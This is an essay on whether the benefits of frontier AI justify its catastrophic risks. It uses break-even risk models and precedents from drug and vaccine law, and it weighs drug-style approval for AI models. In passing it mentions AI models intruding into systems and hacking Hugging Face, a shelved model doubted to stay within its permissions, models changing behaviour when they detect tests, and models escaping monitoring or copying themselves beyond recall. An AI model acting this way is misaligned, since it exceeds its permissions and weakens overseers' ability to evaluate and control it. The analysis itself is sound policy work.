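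By September 2026, Amodei believed that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026) quotes him saying in November that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, and other doctors called that timeline impossible. Drug executives in Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* object that AI can't bypass clinical trials and regulatory approval. Even if AI designs a drug quickly, doctors need years to learn whether patients who take it live longer.

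AI has already brought some medical benefits, but they are much smaller than those promised. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, screening with AI found 244 breast cancers, compared with 203 using the usual method, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Finding more cancers does not prove that more women will survive. AI drug discovery has had mixed results. A drug that Insilico Medicine found with AI improved lung function in patients with a fatal lung disease in a small trial published in 2025, but an eczema drug from another AI company, BenevolentAI, failed in 2023.

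AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* scores 18 of Amodei's 2024 predictions on a scale from 0 to 100. At the end of November 2026, the average score was 18. Cancer treatment scored 20 and economic growth scored 5. These scores are an anonymous website's judgments, and they aren't limited to what AI has achieved. For example, the news listed under infectious disease is about measles.

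The screening program and the lung drug came from specialized systems rather than frontier general-purpose models. A frontier developer can't use benefits like these to justify taking catastrophic risks, because people could have had them without those risks.

### The break-even risk

Suppose that people's total welfare would be U₀ without AI and U₁ if AI goes well, and count extinction as zero. If building AI carries a probability p of extinction, the expected welfare from building it is (1 − p) × U₁. Building it is better than going without as long as this is greater than U₀. The two options are equally good at the break-even risk, p*:

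p* = 1 − U₀/U₁

If U₀ is 100 and U₁ is 150, the break-even risk is 1 − 100/150, or one third. If U₁ is only 102, it is about 2%.

We can also start from a risk, such as Amodei's 10% to 25%, and ask how much better AI would have to make life to justify it. U₁ must be at least 111 for a 10% risk and at least 133 for a 25% risk. U measures how good people's lives are, and doubling someone's income does not make their life twice as good. Raising welfare by a third may therefore be harder than it sounds, even for a technology that cures most diseases and multiplies incomes.

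### Why cures count for more than growth

How much people gain from growth depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. Jones (2023) measures this in *The A.I. Dilemma* with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling someone's spending halves the value they get from each further dollar. If γ is 2, doubling cuts that value to a quarter, and if γ is 3, to an eighth. For any γ above 1, even infinite wealth can improve a life by only a finite amount.

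In Jones's first model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's annual spending. Running the AI for another year therefore carries an expected loss of 1% of six years' spending, or 6% of one year's, which is less than the 10% gain, so the risk is worth taking at first. But as people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further spending, and society should stop running the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's spending.

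If γ is 1, society should stop after 40 years, when spending has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not start at all, because each year's expected loss of 12% exceeds the 10% gain.

Jones's second model treats extinction as a single gamble at the outset. It compares a world with AI to one that keeps growing at 2% a year, and gives the largest risk worth taking:

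| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite wealth | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, growth justifies only a small risk, and even infinite growth would justify barely more. Longer lives justify much more risk because they don't lose value the way extra money does. Amodei's figure of 10% to 25% is well above the limit for growth alone and just below the limit for growth with a halved death rate. Whether the risk is justified therefore depends more on his dispute with the doctors over cures than on any dispute over how rich AI will make us.

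Jones calls his annual risks "completely made up" and chose them only to show how the trade-off works. A single assumption can also change his results so much that nobody should treat them as permission to take the risk. When he gives more weight to the future, sets γ at 2 and assumes AI brings infinite wealth, the acceptable risk is 3% if AI leaves death rates unchanged and 91% if it halves them, because every later generation would live longer too.

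### Acting now or waiting

People condemned Ford for leaving a safer part out of the Pinto to save a few dollars, not for making the car, which was useful. The equivalent for an AI developer is what it gains by skipping a precaution or finishing sooner, perhaps a few months' lead over a rival or a cure that arrives a year earlier. Comparing Ford's few dollars with every cure AI might bring sets the saving from one shortcut against the value of an entire technology. AI's large benefits therefore distinguish developers more from cigarette makers, whose product had little to offer however carefully they made it, than from Ford.

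Suppose again that welfare is 100 without AI. Building AI now would bring it to 150, with a 10% risk of extinction. Waiting a few years would cut the risk to 4%, but some benefits would come late, so welfare would reach only 147.

- Acting now: 0.90 × 150 = 135
- Waiting: 0.96 × 147 = 141

Both options are better than going without AI, and the 10% risk of acting now is far below the break-even risk of one third. A developer that compared AI only with no AI would therefore build it now, even though waiting is the better option here. Whether waiting is better depends on how much it reduces the risk. If it cut the risk only to 9%, it would give 0.91 × 147, or about 134, and acting now would be slightly better.

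*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) examines this trade-off for people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. It starts with an all-or-nothing choice about whether to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. If welfare is measured in years of life, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or one third.

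Bostrom's conclusions are less dramatic when developers have the option of waiting. He assumes that safety research steadily lowers the risk while people go on dying of other causes. When the initial risk is low, it is usually best to launch at once. Higher risks justify waiting, though mostly for less than ten years. Very slow safety progress also favors an early launch, because waiting achieves little. In many of his scenarios, it is best to build a sufficiently capable system and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully, because researchers can learn more from the real system than from its weaker predecessors.

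Amodei makes a similar argument about timing. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying that year's models to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His view complicates any defense of the industry's present pace that rests on AI's benefits, because he is among those promising the largest benefits and he thinks the industry should slow down.

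A pause can also go wrong. Bostrom warns that research could move underground or into the military, that countries could cheat on an agreement, and that computer hardware could keep improving, letting AI leap ahead when the pause ends. In the example above, a pause that left the risk at 10% would reduce expected welfare from 135 to 132.

### The taxi and the Faust parameter

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines riding in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to open for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Altman, who was then about to release GPT-5. He sees three differences: nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, the stakes are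 vastly larger, and the driver at least asks his passengers. He thinks all three give Altman even more reason to hold back.

The larger stakes don't clearly support that conclusion, because the possible benefits are vastly larger too. For a passenger with 40 years to live, saving five minutes is worth about a one in four million risk of death, so 1% is absurdly high. The example is persuasive because the benefit is tiny, and Bostrom would deny that the benefits of AI are tiny. The driver's request for permission is a better point against Altman, since it would matter however large the benefits were.

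The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, while he was working on safety at OpenAI. In it, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that humanity could learn the answers to all its greatest questions. He hoped, for example, that AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He wrote that his own parameter might be as high as 2%. By the break-even formula, a parameter of 2% means he values those answers at about a fiftieth of everything humanity would otherwise have.

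In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that his 2% figure was the risk of disaster he would accept, though some readers had taken it as a prediction. He also predicted about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and about the same or a higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity.

Häggström says only that his own Faust parameter is far below the present risk, which he thinks is more than 10%. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. He also warns against allowing 2% for each new model, because the risks of successive releases accumulate. The Faust parameter is useful because people have to state how much risk they would accept. But Aaronson's willingness to accept 2% does not permit OpenAI to impose that risk on someone who would accept only one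 in a million.

### Who gains, and who does the sum

Total welfare can hide large differences between people. Suppose AI would give everyone 30 more years. An old man with 10 years left would break even at a risk of death of 1 − 10/40, or 75%. A child with 70 years left would break even at 1 − 70/100, or 30%. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from haste, and he argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favors moving faster. His argument is a fair challenge to healthy, comfortable people who want to stop AI, but it works only if the benefits reach the poor.

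Developers are also in an unusual position because their founders and shareholders get profits and glory on top of the cures if AI goes well, but lose no more than everyone else if it goes badly. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity.

The people estimating the benefits also stand to profit. Amodei's forecast about cancer came in a 42-minute video for prospective shareholders, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). Two years earlier he had written that it was bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", or praising what you have invested in. He may be sincere, but an optimistic estimate can make an unacceptable risk look acceptable. A developer that believes U₁ is 150 when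 it is really 102 will think a 30% risk is acceptable, although the true limit is 2%.

In 2007, General Motors estimated that a recall to fix its faulty ignition switch would cost about $100 million. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, Viscusi (2015) found no evidence that anyone at the company estimated how many lives the recall would save. General Motors later attributed 124 deaths to the switch. At the Department of Transportation's value of $9.2 million per death prevented, preventing them would have been worth about $1.1 billion. The company couldn't have known the death toll in 2007, but it could have estimated it.

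An outsider can sometimes correct such calculations. In 1982 the US workplace safety agency proposed a rule on hazardous chemicals and valued each death at the victim's lost earnings and medical costs. The White House budget office rejected the rule because the costs exceeded the benefits. The government asked Viscusi to settle the dispute. He used the value that workers place on avoiding small risks of death, which was about ten times higher. The benefits then exceeded the costs, and the administration approved the rule. METR already reviews Anthropic's claims about risk, and a developer that uses large benefits to justify its risks should let outsiders review its claims about benefits too.

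Some people would reject the calculation even if it were done honestly, because they think individuals have rights that benefits to others can't override. Most of us believe a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with his organs. The break-even formula ignores such rights. It treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97 people in every hundred. With Bostrom's numbers, it would justify killing those 97 now to give the other three 1,400 years each, which almost everyone would find monstrous.

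But a right that blocked every risk would also ban driving, and Häggström accepts that giving each person a veto would end technological progress. In *Full speed ahead!*, he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent, and doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He may be wrong about that, but a company can't assume people agree without asking them. Even a vote would not fully answer the objection from rights, because the people who lost it would still face the risk.

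### The deaths that waiting would cost

Refusing to build AI would also lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. People who want to stop AI should have an answer for patients who might die waiting for a cure. One important difference from Bostrom's comparison is that a patient normally decides whether to have an operation, and the operation endangers nobody else.

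The point about lives lost is strongest against a permanent ban and much weaker against a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. Even if AI could end all death on the day it arrived, a one-year delay would cause no more deaths, on average, than a 0.8% chance of extinction. A one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused, even without counting anyone born later. Bostrom's timing model makes waiting look worse than this, partly because it assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, about three times the real rate.

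## Why society accepts hazardous medicines and vaccines

Drug companies knowingly sell products that injure some of the people who take them. The makers of the oral polio vaccine, for example, knew that it occasionally caused polio. They profited from it, as cigarette makers did from cigarettes, yet few people think they were wrong to sell it. The size of the benefit explains part of this. But the makers of some useful medicines have been disgraced, and the break-even risk can't explain why, because it doesn't account for how a company behaves.

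### "Unavoidably unsafe" products

American courts often follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of injury law written by a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under section 402A, published in 1965, a company that sells a defective and unreasonably dangerous product must pay for the injuries the product causes, even if the company "exercised all possible care". Lawyers call this strict liability because the victim does not have to prove negligence.

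A note to that section, known as comment k, exempts some products that nobody yet knows how to make safe. Its main example, in the text given by Climate Change and Public Health Law Site's *Comment k* (2002), is the rabies vaccine of the time, which often did serious damage. Rabies itself leads to "a dreadful death", so selling the vaccine was still justified. The exemption has four conditions:

- With present knowledge, nobody can make the product safe for its ordinary use.
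- The company prepares the product properly.
- The company gives proper directions and warnings.
- The known risk appears reasonable, given how useful the product is.

New and experimental drugs can qualify too, if the limited experience with them justifies selling them.

Comment k might appeal to an AI developer because nobody knows how to make the most capable models reliably safe, but that satisfies only the first condition. Being unable to make a product safe is normally a reason not to sell it. The rabies vaccine was an exception because the patient would otherwise probably die. The exemption also covers only strict liability, so a careless manufacturer is still liable.

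Courts have taken the condition about warnings seriously. The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) describes the case of a 39-year-old man who developed polio after taking Wyeth's oral vaccine at a mass clinic. The package leaflet mentioned the risk to adults, but the pharmacist had not read it. Wyeth argued that it had done enough by telling the local medical society about the risk. In 1968 a federal appeals court disagreed, because no doctor had weighed the risks for each person and Wyeth knew that its warnings weren't reaching the people being vaccinated.

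Lawyers still disagree about how far the exemption should go. In *White v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc* (Douglas, 1988), an Ohio judge agreed with his colleagues that a vaccine is not "unavoidably unsafe" merely because it is a vaccine, but he dissented when they exempted the whooping cough vaccine before them. In *Generic Product Risks*, the law professor Joseph Page rejects the exemption altogether. He finds comment k ambiguous and argues for strict liability even when the danger comes from the nature of the product. This is more reasonable than it may sound, because strict liability makes a company pay for an injury without accusing it of wrongdoing.

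### Cutter Laboratories: liable but not negligent

In April 1955, researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked, and the US government licensed it within hours, as *'Injections-While-You-Dance'* recounts. Manufacturers were supposed to kill the poliovirus in the vaccine with formaldehyde, but some of the vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, a California company, still contained live virus.

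About 120,000 doses were contaminated, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. These doses exposed at least 220,000 people to the virus, including 100,000 who merely lived with a vaccinated child. The outbreak severely paralyzed 164 people and killed 10. Cutter recalled the vaccine before the end of April.

Two families sued Cutter. Time's *Cutter in Court* reported that the jury voted 10 to 2 that Cutter had not been negligent, but 11 to 1 to make it pay for breaking an implied warranty, an unspoken promise that a product is fit for its purpose. The jurors complained that the warranty law was "extremely harsh". They awarded the two children $139,000 and their parents $8,300, according to the California District Court of Appeal's *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories* (1960).

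Cutter appealed, arguing that strict liability would slow the development of new medicines. The court thought this argument might have had merit if the vaccine had only failed to prevent polio, but gave it little weight because the vaccine had caused the disease. Comment k, which came five years later, would probably not have helped Cutter either, since a killed-virus vaccine that contained live virus was not "properly prepared".

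In *The Cutter Incident*, a review of a book by the pediatrician Paul Offit, Treanor (2006) agrees with the jury that Cutter was not negligent. Cutter followed the available guidelines and released only batches that had passed the recommended safety tests. But the tests were not sensitive enough to detect small amounts of live virus, and a seemingly trivial change of filters had made the process for killing the virus less reliable.

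The jury therefore answered two questions separately, whether Cutter had behaved badly and whether it should pay. We can do the same with AI developers. A developer that took every reasonable precaution might still owe compensation to a company its agents hacked, and paying would not be an admission of recklessness. But passing the recommended tests is a weaker defense for an AI developer than it was for Cutter, because developers largely choose their own tests.

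### Thalidomide and the power to refuse

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes the disaster that led to American drug regulation. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was toxic. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The owner denied responsibility, and the law had not required him to test for safety. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it.

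In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. Merrell could start selling the drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, found the company's data inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the clock each time. In November 1961 doctors in West Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. It had harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. *Certified Safe* puts the number at 17 in the United States, where Merrell had given tablets to doctors as part of a supposed trial.

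Congress responded in 1962 by giving the FDA 180 days to decide whether to approve a drug and by requiring clinical trials to show that the drug was effective as well as safe.

When Kelsey first turned down Merrell's application, no one at the FDA knew that thalidomide caused birth defects. She could refuse anyway because the law required the company to show that its drug was safe. If she had needed proof of harm, thousands of American children might have been born with those defects. In AI, by contrast, critics who want to stop a release are usually told to prove that the model is dangerous.

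### Vioxx and the handling of evidence

FDA approval in 1999 did not protect Merck's reputation when its painkiller Vioxx turned out to cause heart attacks. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause dangerous stomach bleeding, and Merck ran a trial with 8,076 arthritis patients to show that Vioxx was gentler. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. Each year, there were 2.1 serious stomach problems per 100 patients on Vioxx and 4.5 per 100 on naproxen. But 17 patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 taking naproxen.

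Merck argued that Vioxx only looked bad by comparison because naproxen, like aspirin, protects the heart. This was possible, but the trial could not test it because no patients took a placebo. In 2001 the FDA reprimanded Merck for playing down the heart risk in its promotion of Vioxx. The journal's editors later learned that three more Vioxx patients had suffered heart attacks, which made the count 20 on Vioxx to 4 on naproxen. At least two of the paper's authors had known this months before publication. Merck replied that the three heart attacks came after the cutoff date set for the analysis.

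A later trial did compare Vioxx with a placebo, in 2,586 people. Forty-six people taking Vioxx had a heart attack, a stroke or another problem caused by a blood clot, compared with 26 taking the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits, without admitting fault.

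Vioxx was still useful for some people. In February 2005 a panel of FDA advisers voted 17 to 15 that Merck could sell it again, presumably with stronger warnings. Someone who bled easily and had a healthy heart might reasonably have chosen it. People therefore blamed Merck less for selling a drug with a deadly side effect than for promoting it for four years while preferring the most comforting explanation of the evidence.

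An AI developer can make the same mistake without lying. Further experiments led Anthropic to withdraw its first, more comforting explanation of its models' intrusions. This correction compares well with Merck's conduct, although Anthropic had much less money at stake in the wording than Merck had in Vioxx.

### Swine flu and the government's promise to pay

In early 1976 a flu virus similar to the 1918 pandemic virus infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Federal health officials decided to vaccinate the whole population before winter. One of their advisers wanted to store the vaccine and wait to see whether the virus spread, but the others thought waiting was too dangerous.

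In 1976, the manufacturers of the swine flu vaccine would not release it unless the government protected them from lawsuits. They could not get affordable insurance, and they did not want to bear the risk with so little time for safety testing. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, write that this ultimatum made the public suspect something was wrong with the vaccine. In August, Congress made the federal government the defendant in any claim, but allowed it to recover what it paid from a negligent manufacturer.

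The program vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Officials had set up an unusually thorough system for detecting side effects, and it picked up extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The National Research Council gives the rate as one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or one per 200,000 in a later study, which implies between 225 and 450 cases in all. Officials halted the program on December 16, and the pandemic never came.

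A trial before the program could hardly have found this risk. If a side effect strikes a fraction p of patients, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. At a rate of about one in 100,000, a trial would have needed roughly 300,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing even one case caused by the vaccine. It would have needed far more to detect an increase, because some people develop the syndrome without the vaccine. Sencer and Millar, who helped to run the program, conclude that rare reactions appear only after very many people have received a product.

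In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, announced that people who had developed the syndrome would not have to prove negligence, because the consent form had not mentioned that risk and the government had urged millions of people to have the injection. By the end of 1983 the government had paid more than $73 million, or less than $2 for each person vaccinated. Califano's second reason could also apply to AI, since a government that urges companies to quickly build a hazardous technology takes on part of the responsibility for what happens.

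### The vaccine bargain of 1986

Lawsuits over a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough multiplied in the early 1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped making it, and the third estimated that its possible liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Congress feared that the vaccine would soon be unavailable.

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 therefore gave manufacturers immunity from many lawsuits in exchange for a tax on each dose, which pays into a fund for people injured by vaccines. Claimants don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. The fund covers medical costs and lost earnings, but pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering. *Products in a Pandemic* traces the caps on damages to 1976, when the government had exposed itself to unlimited claims.

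The fund has paid just over 10,000 claims for more than 5 billion doses given between 2006 and 2023, according to *Dispelling Vaccine Legal Myths*. That is about two claims per million doses, although the agency that runs the program says it is one per million.

In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 2 that the Act bars every claim that a vaccine's design was defective. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures as a baby in 1992, after a dose of the combined vaccine. The special court that hears vaccine injury claims rejected hers, so her parents sued the manufacturer, arguing that it could have sold a safer design. The Act protects companies from claims over side effects that were "unavoidable", a word that echoes comment k, and the justices held that this protection covered the family's claim. Families can still sue over a badly made batch or, in some cases, an inadequate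 warning.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the ruling left no one to make sure manufacturers improve their vaccines as science advances. Her worry was reasonable, because American babies did not routinely get a gentler whooping cough vaccine until the late 1990s, although Japan had used one since 1981. It is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to the immunity, because the new vaccine also had to go through trials.

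An AI developer that asked for similar protection would have to accept similar conditions. Vaccine makers pay for their protection through the tax, and they receive it only after a regulator has examined their product. *Policy strategies for inclusion of pregnant and lactating women in vaccine research* notes that the 1986 program does not cover injuries during vaccine trials, though a separate law for emergencies can. A compensation fund also works only if claims are small enough for it to pay. Congress has limited the liability of nuclear plants too, where a single accident could cost far more than any vaccine injury.

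### How AI compares at the end of 2026

These cases suggest seven conditions under which people accept a hazardous medicine: staged testing before sale, an independent regulator that can refuse to approve it, warnings, benefits for the people who take the risk, monitoring, withdrawal if something goes wrong, and compensation. No drug meets all of these conditions perfectly, and frontier AI meets some of them in part.

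**Staged testing.** A new drug is usually tested on animals, then on a few dozen volunteers, then on hundreds of patients, then on thousands. AI developers also test their models and sometimes give them to selected partners first, but they decide for themselves how much testing is enough. Early drug trials also confine any harm to a few people, whereas the harm from OpenAI's test spread to Hugging Face.

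The FDA can keep a drug off the market until its maker shows that it is safe, but no American agency can do the same with an AI model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they don't need the state's permission to release a model. The European Union's AI Act is stricter. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the largest risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to order a model off the market. That power applies mainly after release, so it is closer to a drug recall than to Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide at the FDA.

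Outside auditors, such as METR at Anthropic, fill part of this gap, and six companies have agreed to hire them by December 31 under the voluntary White House Accord. An auditor can embarrass a company with a bad report but can't block a release the way Kelsey could keep Merrell's drug out of pharmacies.

A patient who reads the warning on a medicine can refuse to take it, but nobody can refuse a risk from AI that falls on everyone. Vaccines fit this contrast less neatly because a vaccinated child can infect a parent, and Cutter's polio vaccine endangered whole households. But those households were also in danger from polio itself, and the vaccination program reduced that danger. Many people will benefit from AI too, but the benefits and risks may fall on different people.

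**Monitoring.** In 1976, health officials needed only ten weeks to notice a side effect that struck about one person in 100,000. Anthropic took seven months to discover an intrusion by one of its models. AI developers should find monitoring easier than health officials did, because their computers can record everything a model writes, so they probably have less excuse for failing this condition than any other.

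A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off faster than Merck could pull a drug from pharmacies. It can also decide not to release a model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the fall of 2026 because tests raised doubts about whether it would stay within its permissions, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report. But no one can recall a model that anyone can download, and many of the best Chinese models are downloadable.

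No fund compensates people injured by AI. They have to sue, and will usually have to show that the developer was at fault or that its product was defective.

Only governments can create a regulator or a compensation fund, so a developer can fairly say it isn't to blame for the lack of either. But Massengill had no legal duty to test its medicine in 1937, and people still blamed the company because it could have tested the mixture on a few animals. Similarly, a developer can monitor its agents, give outsiders enough time to test a model, and promise in advance not to release it if they find a serious danger. Until it does those things, it can't claim the acceptance that people give to drug makers merely because its product is also useful and dangerous.

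### Approving AI models like drugs

In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton proposed that AI companies should have to convince a regulator that a model is safe before they release it. He pointed out that a drug company has to persuade the FDA before it can sell a new drug, and IT之家 quotes him as saying this costs about a billion dollars. He thinks AI needs "at least" such a requirement. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) emphasizes that this would move the burden of proof from society to the developer. Hinton thinks AI is too useful to stop, but he guesses that governments may have only a year or two to prepare.

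The idea briefly had support in the White House. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that officials were considering an order under which companies would release some models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). President Trump then called off a planned signing because he feared the order would slow American companies down. The version he signed on June 2 cut the maximum time for government review from 90 days to 30 (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026).

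Even that review is voluntary. The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to share models with advanced hacking abilities before giving them to other partners, and states that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that the order does not compel companies to share information about their latest models. According to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks was pleased that the order ruled out an "FDA for AI". The order also bases review only on hacking ability, so a model that was bad at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not trigger a review.

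*Certified Safe* describes a possible compulsory system, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. The developer would then run the experiments, and the regulator would verify the results. If the model passed, the regulator would set the conditions for its use and continue to supervise it after release.

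Starting before training is a good idea, because a rule that applied only at sale would not have covered the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Drug regulation also starts before sale, since an American company normally needs the FDA's permission before it gives an experimental drug to its first human volunteer. Enforcement would be harder for AI. *Certified Safe* lists the risk that a developer would quietly use an unapproved model inside the company, along with the difficulty of choosing a threshold and the harm to innovation.

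Delay would also do harm. Regulators get far more blame for approving a harmful drug than for holding up a good one, because the patients who die waiting rarely know what would have saved them. An AI regulator would probably face the same pressure and might be too cautious with models that pose little danger.

### Can any trial test for a catastrophe?

The most serious objection to drug-style approval is that a trial works by letting a few people come to harm. Researchers count the heart attacks among several thousand patients to protect millions of others, but they can't do this with human extinction. By the same 3/p rule, a regulator could be 95% confident that a model's risk of causing extinction was below 1% only after releasing it in about 300 separate worlds and finding that humanity survived in all of them.

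Aircraft regulators have dealt with part of this problem. Under American guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should be less likely than about one in a billion per hour of flight. No manufacturer can test that directly, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead measure how often each part fails and calculate how likely a part and all its backups are to fail together. Regulators can therefore approve an aircraft without waiting for enough crashes to measure the risk directly.

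This works because engineers understand the parts and have good reason to think that many of them fail independently. Nobody can yet break an AI model into parts with known failure rates. Its safeguards may not be independent either, since a second model that monitors the first could have the same blind spots. AI models can also respond to signs that they are being tested, which drugs and aircraft can't do. Claude often writes about whether its situation is real, and Anthropic has found that this affects what it does.

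A regulator can still test for things that would have to happen before a catastrophe. It can check whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, whether it can escape from a monitored computer, and whether the developer notices when it tries. Drug regulators do something similar when they approve a drug because it lowers blood pressure, without waiting years to see whether it prevents strokes. The danger is approving a product on evidence only loosely connected to what people care about. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that this had happened with AI in medicine. Only 34 of the devices the FDA had cleared were linked to registered prospective trials, and just three had studies that measured outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

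The objection is right that no approval process could certify a frontier model as safe from catastrophe the way a large trial can show that a pill is safe for the heart. But that doesn't mean developers should be free to release models without approval. Under drug law, a company that can't produce adequate evidence of safety can't sell its drug, and the main exceptions are for patients with few other options. The rabies vaccine was justified on little evidence because each patient was likely to die without it. To justify an exception for frontier AI on the same grounds, developers would have to show that people are in comparable danger without the next model, or at least without getting it this year.

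## Catastrophes that cannot be repaired or compensated

Cutter's polio vaccine paralyzed 164 people, but doctors, courts and legislators could still deal with the damage afterwards. They might not be able to after the worst AI catastrophes. An unrecoverable catastrophe is a loss after which society cannot repair the damage, compensate the victims or try again. Human extinction is the clearest example, but a permanent loss of control to AI systems would also qualify, even if most people survived it.

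### How accountability reached past companies

Patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks, researchers confirmed the danger, and Merck withdrew the drug and paid to settle lawsuits. Tobacco followed much the same course, but nearly half a century passed between the studies of 1950 and the 1998 settlement in which the largest cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. Disasters also led to new laws. The deaths from Massengill's medicine, for example, persuaded Congress to require evidence that drugs were safe.

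All this came too late to save the people who died. But it protected people who had not yet bought the product, and the prospect of paying gave other companies a reason to be careful. An unrecoverable catastrophe would disrupt every stage of this process.

In the corporate precedents, harm to some people warned the rest. Extinction would leave no one to learn from it. Smaller incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, might come first, but they may look nothing like the one that causes extinction.

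No trial can measure the risk of extinction, so the evidence has to come from tests, near misses and arguments. People will dispute that evidence more than they disputed a count of heart attacks in a drug trial.

A lawsuit needs a plaintiff, a defendant with money and a working court. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that nobody could sue over extinction, and that even a lesser catastrophe might leave no functioning legal system.

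Withdrawing the product may not help either. Ford could recall the Pinto because the cars did not spread on their own. A developer could not recall a model that had copied itself onto computers around the world, or a virus that the model had helped someone design.

New rules come last, and they help only if similar harm could happen again. The 1938 drug law, for example, protected children who might otherwise have taken another untested medicine.

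### The judgment-proof problem

Lawsuits stop deterring companies at harms much smaller than human extinction. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay for the harm it does. Such a company can't lose more than it owns, so once a disaster would take all of that, making the disaster even worse costs the company nothing.

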